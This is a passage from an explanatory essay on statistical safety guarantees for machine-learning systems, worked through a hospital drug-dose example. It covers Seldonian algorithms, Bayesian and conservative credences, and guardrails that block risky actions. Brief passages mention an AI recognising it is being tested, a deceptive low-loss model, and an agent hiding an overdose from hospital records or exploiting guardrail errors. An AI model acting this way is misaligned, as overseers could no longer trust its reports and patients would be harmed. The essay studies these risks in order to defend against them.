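The overall figure looks good because 905 runs return nothing. If the procedure returns a model in a fraction r of its runs, the share of returned models that are unsafe is at most δ/r. That limit is 5.3% for a procedure that returns a model 95% of the time, but 53% for this one. Designers should report both δ and how often their procedures return a model, since users need both to calculate this limit.

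Users can make the problem worse by trying again. A hospital that gets "No Solution Found" will probably collect more data and repeat the procedure until it gets a model. In this example, that takes between ten and eleven attempts on average, and the resulting model is unsafe 47% of the time, even if every attempt uses new patients. The 5% limit applies to each attempt separately, so to limit the risk over ten attempts to 5%, the hospital could use δ = 0.5% for each.

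Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that an unsafe candidate passes as often as 5% of the time only if its failure rate is barely above the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1% and the test requires 299 patients without a failure, a model with a failure rate just over 1% passes about 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% passes 0.24% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% passes less than once in a million. If all 900 unsafe candidates had a failure rate of 2%, about two would pass, and only 4% of the released models would be unsafe. The share can reach 47% only if the unsafe models that pass have failure rates so close to 1% that the hospital would very nearly have accepted them.

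They can add that no useful test could guarantee a low share of unsafe models among those released, because that share depends on how good the candidates are. The hospital also has to decide whether to adopt the procedure before it sees any result, so the relevant question then is how often the procedure will lead it to install an unsafe model. That rate is 4.5%, much lower than the 90% if it installed every candidate.

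This reply is a convincing defence of using the procedure, and it shows that the 47% would usually involve little extra harm. But it depends on the test reliably rejecting much worse models, and the t-test with 100 patients did not. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that the 95% doesn't apply to the model that the hospital receives.

### Retraining with different seeds

Developers can also estimate how often a procedure produces safe models by running it repeatedly. UMass Amherst's *Plotting* advises this because a single run that finds a solution is encouraging but reveals little about how often the algorithm produces unsafe models. If developers train 59 dose models on 59 separately drawn datasets and all are safe, they can state with 95% confidence that the procedure produces safe models at least 95% of the time. Establishing that each model is safe requires either a simulator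 or a large test for each one.

Most developers don't have 59 datasets, so they usually keep the data and change only the seed. The variation between these runs shows how much the result depends on arbitrary choices in training, but not how much it depends on which patients were in the data. Suppose that 10% of the datasets the developers might have collected include records from almost no children, and that every model trained on one of these datasets is unsafe, while every model trained on any other is safe. The procedure then succeeds 90% of the time, but 100 runs on one dataset will give either 100 safe models or 100 unsafe ones.

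Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence of safety, but disagreement can be useful. If ten retrained models recommend between 38 and 42 milligrams for most patients, but between 30 and 70 for one patient, the data and the training method do not determine that patient's dose, and the hospital could refer the case to a specialist. If only some seeds produce safe models, developers have a reason to test each model separately, while accounting for the fact that they are choosing among several.

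A developer may be able to afford only one full training run of a large model. Even if that model is certainly safe, one success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the procedure produces a safe model at least 5% of the time. Repeated runs of smaller models can help, but using them as evidence requires assuming that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones. Developers can also repeat cheaper stages, such as fine-tuning, from the same starting model, though this doesn't measure variation in the earlier training. The test of the final model on fresh cases needs no second training run, so it is the main statistical evidence available for a model trained once.

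### A bound derived from how training moves

Mathematics might replace repeated runs if it could show that training almost never leads to unsafe parameters. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, proves a result of this kind for an idealised form of training. The parameters move continuously according to

dθ = −∇J(θ) dt + σ dW

J is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. The first term moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the second adds random jolts whose size depends on σ. Let A be a set of unsafe parameters. Oberman bounds the probability that the parameters are in A at time t, where the randomness comes from the starting point and the jolts.

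If training runs for long enough, the probability of each region settles down. The long-run density at θ is proportional to exp(−2J(θ)/σ²), so parameters with a high loss are improbable. Writing P for the long-run probability of A, Oberman proves that

Pr(θ is in A at time t) ≤ P + √(χ² × P) × e^(−ct)

Here χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from the long-run one, and c is the smallest curvature of the loss. The second term shrinks as training continues. If P is one in a million, χ² is 10,000 and c is 1, the limit starts at about 10% and falls to two in a million by time 11.5.

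The waiting time is necessary because training can pass through an unsafe region on its way to a safe one. Oberman gives an example with a single parameter that starts at 10 and eventually settles around 0. The unsafe region runs from 4 to 6, and in the long run the parameter has about a 0.003% chance of being there. But at time 0.69, the parameter is close to 5 and has a 75% chance of being in the unsafe region. A developer who stopped training then would probably get an unsafe model, even though fully trained models are almost always safe.

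Oberman also gives a limit that holds at every moment. If no region's starting probability is more than M times its long-run probability, the probability of being in A never exceeds M × P. This doesn't help in the example, because no finite M exists for a parameter that starts at exactly 10.

For some unsafe regions, P falls exponentially as the number of parameters grows, but only if training has enough noise and the region's relevant volume does not grow too quickly with that number. There is no obvious reason to expect such slow growth in a neural network, where many different combinations of parameters could produce the same dangerous doses. Good models can also have a tiny probability. In one of Oberman's examples, a small ball around the best parameters has an exponentially small long-run probability, because most of the probability lies in a shell further out.

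The main theorem assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Oberman regards this as a model of fine-tuning or late training within one basin, and shows that the bound on movement extends to some other shapes. The analysis also assumes that the jolts are equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of the noise in ordinary training. A version of the result for training in discrete steps also assumes equally strong jolts.

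The most restrictive assumption is that the best model is safe and every unsafe model has a noticeably higher loss. In the dose example, the loss measures how closely the model matches specialists' choices, so a model could give dangerous doses to a few patients with a rare gene variant and still have a low loss. Oberman acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover a deceptive model with a low loss, which would need a separate safeguard. The theorem is a valid result about noisy training, but it excludes the unsafe models that developers are most likely to miss.

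### Regulating an existing policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit how far an already trained system may depart from one known to be safe, without changing how it is trained. Both systems are policies, meaning rules that assign a probability to each possible action in each situation. To use this method, a hospital would need a safe policy already in use, records of its results, and an untested new policy that may improve treatment.

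Suppose a hospital's safe policy gives similar patients the higher of two doses 10% of the time, and a new policy would give it 40% of the time. In the hospital's records, the higher dose harmed 2% of the patients who received it and the lower dose harmed nobody, so the safe policy's failure rate is 0.2%. To estimate the new policy's rate, the hospital reweights its records as in importance sampling, counting each harm from the higher dose four times, which gives 0.8%. If the hospital tolerates a failure rate of 0.5%, it can allow the higher dose for up to 25% of these patients.

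The method uses the records to set a cap on this ratio, with an adjustment for the limited amount of data. In use, the system draws actions from the new policy and rejects some so that the cap holds. A low cap keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a high one lets it behave almost like the new policy. The hospital can change its tolerance later without retraining either policy.

If the hospital estimated the risk at many caps and took the highest one that looked acceptable, it would tend to pick a cap whose risk the records happened to understate. Earlier conformal methods avoided this by assuming that the loss changes in only one direction as the user adjusts the setting. That need not be true here, since a bolder policy may be safer for some patients and more dangerous for others. Prinster and colleagues start with the most cautious cap and raise it only while every cap they have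 checked meets the tolerance. Their guarantee requires the choice to be stable, meaning that replacing one record would not change it much.

These ideas were tested on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate limits on risk sometimes led to better designs, because the system wasted fewer evaluations on molecules that could not be made.

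A Seldonian algorithm decides whether to release a candidate, and its δ limits how often it releases an unsafe one. Conformal policy control can always deploy a policy because it can fall back on the safe one. But its guarantee, like the marginal coverage of conformal prediction, is an average over both calibration records and new cases, and it provides no separate confidence level for a particular hospital.

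The method also assumes that patients respond to each dose as they did when the hospital collected its records, and it can learn only about doses that the safe policy sometimes gives. The plain dose model always gives the same dose for the same patient record. If it were the safe policy, the hospital would have no evidence about other doses for that record, and would have to randomize some doses before it could use the method to change the dose.

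## Probability as degree of belief that this system is safe

A hospital that has just received a dose model wants to know how confident to be that the model is safe. A confidence level describes a testing method, and a Seldonian δ describes a training procedure. A credence is about that particular model, because people can be unsure whether it is safe even though the answer is already fixed.

The hospital's pharmacist starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate p that expresses her beliefs before any tests. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her credence in each possible rate according to how probable the results would be at that rate. If none of n patients is harmed, she multiplies her credence in each rate p by (1 − p)^n and rescales so that the total is 1, which gives her posterior.

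Suppose an evaluator has a uniform prior over the model's failure rate p, giving equal credence to equal ranges of p. After 3,000 failure-free tests, her credence that p is above b is (1 − b)^3001, so she can be 95% confident that p is below 0.0998%. The frequentist 95% limit is also 0.0998%, because its formula differs only in using an exponent of 3,000 instead of 3,001. But her 95% is the probability that this model's failure rate is below the limit, given these results, and she could use it to set betting odds. A colleague with a different prior could reach a different probability from the same results.

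### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior gives the pharmacist some odd beliefs, even though it sounds neutral. Before testing, she is 50% confident that the model harms more than half of its patients, and only 0.1% confident that it harms fewer than one in 1,000.

The usual argument for the uniform prior is the principle of indifference, under which someone who knows nothing about the possible values should spread credence evenly over them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that a common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, violates this principle by putting more credence near zero. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit after 3,000 failure-free tests is 0.064%. If the pharmacist spreads her credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million up to 1, the limit is 0.03%. All three priors have some claim to represent ignorance,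 yet their limits differ by up to a factor of three.

If the pharmacist starts with stronger opinions about the failure rate, the tests can have almost no effect on her beliefs. Suppose she thinks the rate is either zero or one in 10,000, with even odds. A model with the higher rate would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time, so a clean result raises her credence in a zero failure rate only to 1 / (1 + 0.74), or about 57%. She would need about 29,400 failure-free tests to reach 95%, and a single failure would reduce that credence to zero.

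A prior can also come from a developer's record. Suppose 90% of a developer's earlier models had a failure rate of 0.15% and 10% had a rate of 0.01%. A model of the worse kind passes all 3,000 tests about 1% of the time. If the pharmacist's model passes them all, she should be 88% confident that it is of the better kind. If only 1% of the earlier models had been that good, her confidence should be 40%. This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even small changes to a system's design can change its behaviour enough to make earlier experience misleading.

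### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

When tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that people who specify a complete prior usually add assumptions they can't justify. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The result is the lowest posterior credence in safety given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

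Suppose the pharmacist is 90% confident, because of how the developers designed the dose model, that it meets a goal of at most one harmful dose in 10,000. She has no other opinion, and the hospital's tolerance is 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, where a model that meets the goal is least likely to pass. It puts the other 10% just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable model is most likely to pass. After n failure-free tests, her credence that the model is within the tolerance is then

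0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

| What the assessor believes before testing | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% | 830 |
| 50% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% | 3,270 |
| 10% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% | 5,710 |
| Uniform prior | 2,994 |
| No prior (frequentist test) | 2,995 |

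Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

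The method is therefore conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified. If the assessor's 90% confidence is too high, the calculation does not correct it. Testing also can't support any limit below the stated goal, because the assessor has given no reason to think that a model meeting the goal does better than the goal requires.

Specifying a prior in less detail can increase the number of tests needed to justify the same credence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests would justify a credence of about 99% that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. They then kept only what the uniform prior implies about three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and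 assumed the worst case for everything else. This raised the requirement by about 42,000 tests, to 46,861.

A single failure can reduce the conservative credence that the model will avoid further failures to zero, however many successes came before or after it. Suppose the pharmacist has stated only that she is 90% confident of a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. After one failure, the worst prior consistent with that statement is one that put 90% on a rate of exactly zero and the rest on a rate close to 1. The failure rules out the zero rate, which leaves only the rate close to 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the stated beliefs do not exclude it. To avoid it, an assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

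### The credence that a system has no faults

If a system will be used millions of times, even a very low failure rate may leave a large chance of at least one failure. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, therefore look at the probability of perfection, the credence that a program has no fault that could cause the failures in question. The probability of getting through T uses is

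Pr(no failure in T uses) = Pr(perfect) + Pr(faulty, but no failure in T uses)

The last term shrinks as T grows, but the probability of perfection stays the same. They give the example of a critical system on a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If the system fails on average once in 10 million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure over that lifetime. Someone who is 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults can put that chance at 10% or less, for any number of flights.

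Tests can strengthen this argument even when the assessor has no opinion about how often a faulty system would fail. Suppose the pharmacist is 50% confident that a program has no faults, and it then passes 3,000 tests. By Salako and Muhammad's formula for this case, she can be at least 69% confident that the next 10,000 uses will all be free of failures. That minimum corresponds to the worst case, in which a faulty program would fail about once in 5,500 uses. With a uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to the program having no faults, the figure would be 23%.

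The conservative figure for the next 300 uses is 97%, which is a reason to introduce a system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers of self-driving cars limit early use to what the conservative calculation supports. Each period of safe operation then provides evidence to support more extensive use.

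Bertolino and Strigini think that a credence of 90% or more in perfection is plausible for a few kinds of program, such as one that only compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They would like assessors to base such credences on how many similar programs turned out to have no defects, but report that hardly anyone collects these statistics. They also recommend testing a program that is probably perfect, because a credence of 99% in perfection doesn't indicate how bad the program would be if it had defects. The Ariane 5 rocket's software had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have revealed it.

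The dose model almost certainly has faults, so this approach can't help with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simpler safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. The hospital could add a short program that blocks any dose above 60 milligrams for patients with poor kidney function. The hospital might reasonably be 99% confident that this program always enforces the cap, though a patient's own limit could be lower.

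### Credence as a constraint on optimisation

If credences about a fixed system make sense, an optimiser could use them to decide which systems to consider. Thomas and colleagues examine this version of the problem:

maximise f(θ) over all θ in Θ, subject to B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ

B measures belief that θ is safe, given the data D. One objection is that the set of admissible systems then depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas a designer's goals are not. This objection is weak. A hospital that installs only models it is 95% confident are safe has the same policy whatever the data are, even though different data would lead it to approve different models.

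They consider another objection "more damning": the procedure may return an unsafe system with probability as high as min(1, δ|Θ|), where |Θ| is the number of candidates. They attribute this to Boole's inequality and omit the steps, which are short. Suppose that any one unsafe candidate passes the constraint for at most a fraction δ of datasets, and let U be the set of unsafe candidates. The procedure can return an unsafe system only if at least one member of U passes, so

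Pr(unsafe system returned) ≤ Σ Pr(θ passes), summing over θ in U, ≤ δ|U| ≤ δ|Θ|

Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit is min(1, δ|Θ|). The worst case is when all the candidates are unsafe and no two pass on the same dataset. With ten candidates and δ = 5%, the procedure then returns an unsafe system 50% of the time, compared with 40% if the candidates pass independently and 5% if they all pass on the same datasets. With twenty candidates, the worst case reaches 100%, and a neural network has far more possible settings than that.

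Thomas and colleagues state this result for scores based on likelihoods and on concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. One of their scores is 1 minus the likelihood of the data if θ is unsafe. For n failure-free tests, that likelihood is at most (1 − ε)^n, so requiring it to be at most δ is the same as the ordinary zero-failure test. The score uses no prior and is not a degree of belief.

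By contrast, a bound from a true posterior still holds after selection, however many candidates there are. Suppose that, given D, the pharmacist's credence that each admissible candidate is unsafe is at most δ. The optimiser chooses one of these candidates using only D, which she has already taken into account. Her credence that the chosen candidate is unsafe is therefore also at most δ, and so is the average of that credence over the datasets she might have seen.

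However, this average weights the possible failure rates by her prior, which may be badly wrong. In the earlier example, developers bring 100 versions of the dose model, each with a failure rate of 0.15%. A pharmacist with a separate uniform prior for each version puts the chance that any of them will pass 3,000 tests at only 3%, and if one does, she will be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The actual chance that at least one passes is 67% if the results are independent, and any version that passes has a failure rate above 0.1%.

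Her mistake was to treat the versions as unrelated. Most of the others will have failed on several patients, which is strong evidence that models made this way harm about 0.15% of patients. If her prior had linked the versions, this evidence would also have counted against the one that passed, and she would have been much less confident that it was safe.

The union-bound objection shows why a constraint on true posteriors cannot replace the Seldonian constraint, which has to hold whatever the true failure rates are. The objection does not make a constraint on true posteriors incoherent.

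### A bound on the probability of harm from each action

A degree of belief can also concern a single action, just as a pharmacist can judge how likely an individual dose is to be safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio) argues for checking each case because tests before release are spot checks, and a system might recognise that it is being tested.

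The guardrail considers many theories, each of which predicts both what the system will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose that three theories about a patient remain:

| Theory | Credence | Probability that the proposed dose harms her |
|---|---|---|
| She processes the drug normally | 90% | 0.1% |
| She has a gene variant that slows its breakdown | 9.99% | 30% |
| She has a very rare metabolic disorder | 0.01% | 90% |

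The credence-weighted average is 3.1%, but if she has the gene variant, the true probability is almost ten times that. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is plausible enough. They rank the theories by posterior credence and keep each one whose credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and those ranked above it. If α is just under 1%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and sets the bound at 30%.

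They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays at or below the bound for every action the system considers, at every time. In the example, α can be just under 1% if δ is 5% and the true theory had a prior of at least 20%.

The proof tracks q, the posterior credence in the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, 1/q does not increase on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which no investor could expect to profit. The chance that 1/q ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying and waiting for that rise. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, q never falls below δ times its starting value, and that product is greater than α. The combined credence of any group of theories is at most 1,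 so the true theory always qualifies.

The 1 − δ is the share of data histories possible under the true theory for which the bound holds. It is not a credence, although the calculation uses credences throughout. The data need not be independent, which suits a system whose actions affect what it observes next. With enough independent data, a simpler rule works, and the guardrail can use only the theory that maximises credence times probability of harm. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

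The bound depends on the true theory being among those considered, and someone has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below one in 20 million. An α that small may lead the guardrail to keep some theory under which almost any action is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, without knowing which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied. A reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as the simple average. A 95% guarantee in this game would require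 α below about one in 20,000, which is close to the cautious extreme.

Larger problems would also make the posterior impossible to calculate exactly. Bengio argues that neural networks could approximate it, and that the approximation would converge to the true posterior as computing power increases, even with limited data. But his paper with colleagues lists the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to exploit them.

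The guardrail's reliance on records to learn about harm creates another difficulty. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If an agent could hide an overdose from the hospital's records, the data would then favour the theory of recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with records as a harm, so that the guardrail could block the first attempt while both theories are still candidates.

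*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes the approach further with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal is risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has. In a hospital where specialists act as the mentors, the system's safety would be relative to theirs. The agent relies on a universal prior, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

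*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio at the non-profit LawZero, describes a system that only makes predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as an alternative to training systems to imitate people and pursue outcomes, which could give them goals their designers did not intend. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with staying silent. The limit applies to the risk the system adds. Doubling a small probability raises the log-odds by about 0.7, whether the probability starts at 1% or at one in a million. People have to decide what counts as harm and how much of an increase to accept.

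### Guarantees that hold inside a world model

Bengio and colleagues place their guardrail within a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. In this programme, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system's behaviour meets the specification. The resulting guarantee can be a probability.

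For the dose model, the world model might be a simulator of how patients absorb and break down the drug. A verifier might then prove that the dose model harms at most one simulated patient in a billion. This bound describes how the dose model behaves in the simulator, so it holds even if the simulator omits a gene variant that real patients carry. A world model that contains several competing hypotheses would cover some of the uncertainty about real patients, but only if one of them is close to the truth. The pharmacist therefore also needs a credence that the world model is accurate enough.

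### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why this credence can matter more than the guarantee. Their paper *Probing the Improbable* (2010) discusses arguments that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth. Someone who reads such an argument should split the probability of disaster into two parts:

Pr(harm) = Pr(harm | argument sound) × Pr(argument sound) + Pr(harm | argument flawed) × Pr(argument flawed)

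Suppose the argument for the dose model puts the risk to each patient at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious mistake. If the model would harm 1% of patients when the argument is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to each patient's risk. This is 10,000 times the stated risk, so lowering the stated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total. The same applies to the 10^−40 in ARC's detector example.

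The pharmacist has to guess the probabilities in the second part, and different guesses give very different totals, so there is reason to look for another kind of evidence, such as tests. If a mistake would mean a failure rate of 1%, 3,000 tests without a failure would practically rule out a mistake. If it would mean a rate of one in 10,000, the same tests would help much less, and the total would still be about 75 times the stated risk.

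The tests may also be flawed. Suppose the pharmacist thinks the dose model's failure rate is either 0.01% or 1%, with even odds. She is 95% confident that the test is sound. If it isn't, every model passes, perhaps because the specialists saw each recommended dose before they set the patient's limit. After 3,000 failure-free tests, she should be 94% confident in the lower rate. After 100,000, her confidence should fall back to about 50%. A sound test would probably have found about ten failures by then even at the lower rate, so the perfect record is mainly evidence that the test is flawed.

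Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found a more extreme version of this effect. They allowed a small credence, such as 5%, that successes tend to come in runs. At the extreme, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so a program that passes the first test passes them all. Under the worst prior that fits these doubts, the credence that a program fails at most once in 10,000 demands rose at first as failure-free tests accumulated, then declined towards zero.

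This result depends on assuming the worst case and on starting with no credence that the program is free of faults. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which some initial credence in this greatly reduces the effect. Even without the worst-case assumption, an assessor who sees a surprisingly long run of successes should check the test before claiming a lower failure rate.

### Checking credences against outcomes

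If the pharmacist is 95% confident that a model is safe and it turns out to be unsafe, her confidence may still have been reasonable. One outcome is little evidence of whether she is well calibrated, so checking her calibration requires comparing many of her stated confidence levels with the outcomes.

Some of them can be about the same system. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars to forecast disengagements, when a human driver takes over. They compared several models' earlier forecasts with what had happened and used the errors to correct later forecasts, rather than trusting any one model. The pharmacist could similarly predict how many recommendations the specialists will overrule each month, then check whether events she gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

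This works for events common enough to count. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the disengagement rate to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Likewise, a pharmacist who accurately predicts overruled doses may still be overconfident about fatal ones.

She can also keep a record across systems. If she is 95% confident that each of 20 models is safe, about one should turn out to be unsafe. If only 80% of such models are safe, she will see four unsafe ones on average, and one or none only 7% of the time. Twenty models would therefore usually be enough to reveal overconfidence this large, although each model needs a large test or long use before anyone knows whether it was safe. She would need hundreds of models to tell whether a credence of 99.9% was justified or should have been 99%.

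A good overall record can hide errors where they matter most. In Bengio and colleagues' game, the guardrail with a high α overestimated the probability of harm more often than their theorem required. But it usually underestimated that probability for actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The pharmacist should therefore check her record separately for the patients and doses she considers most dangerous.
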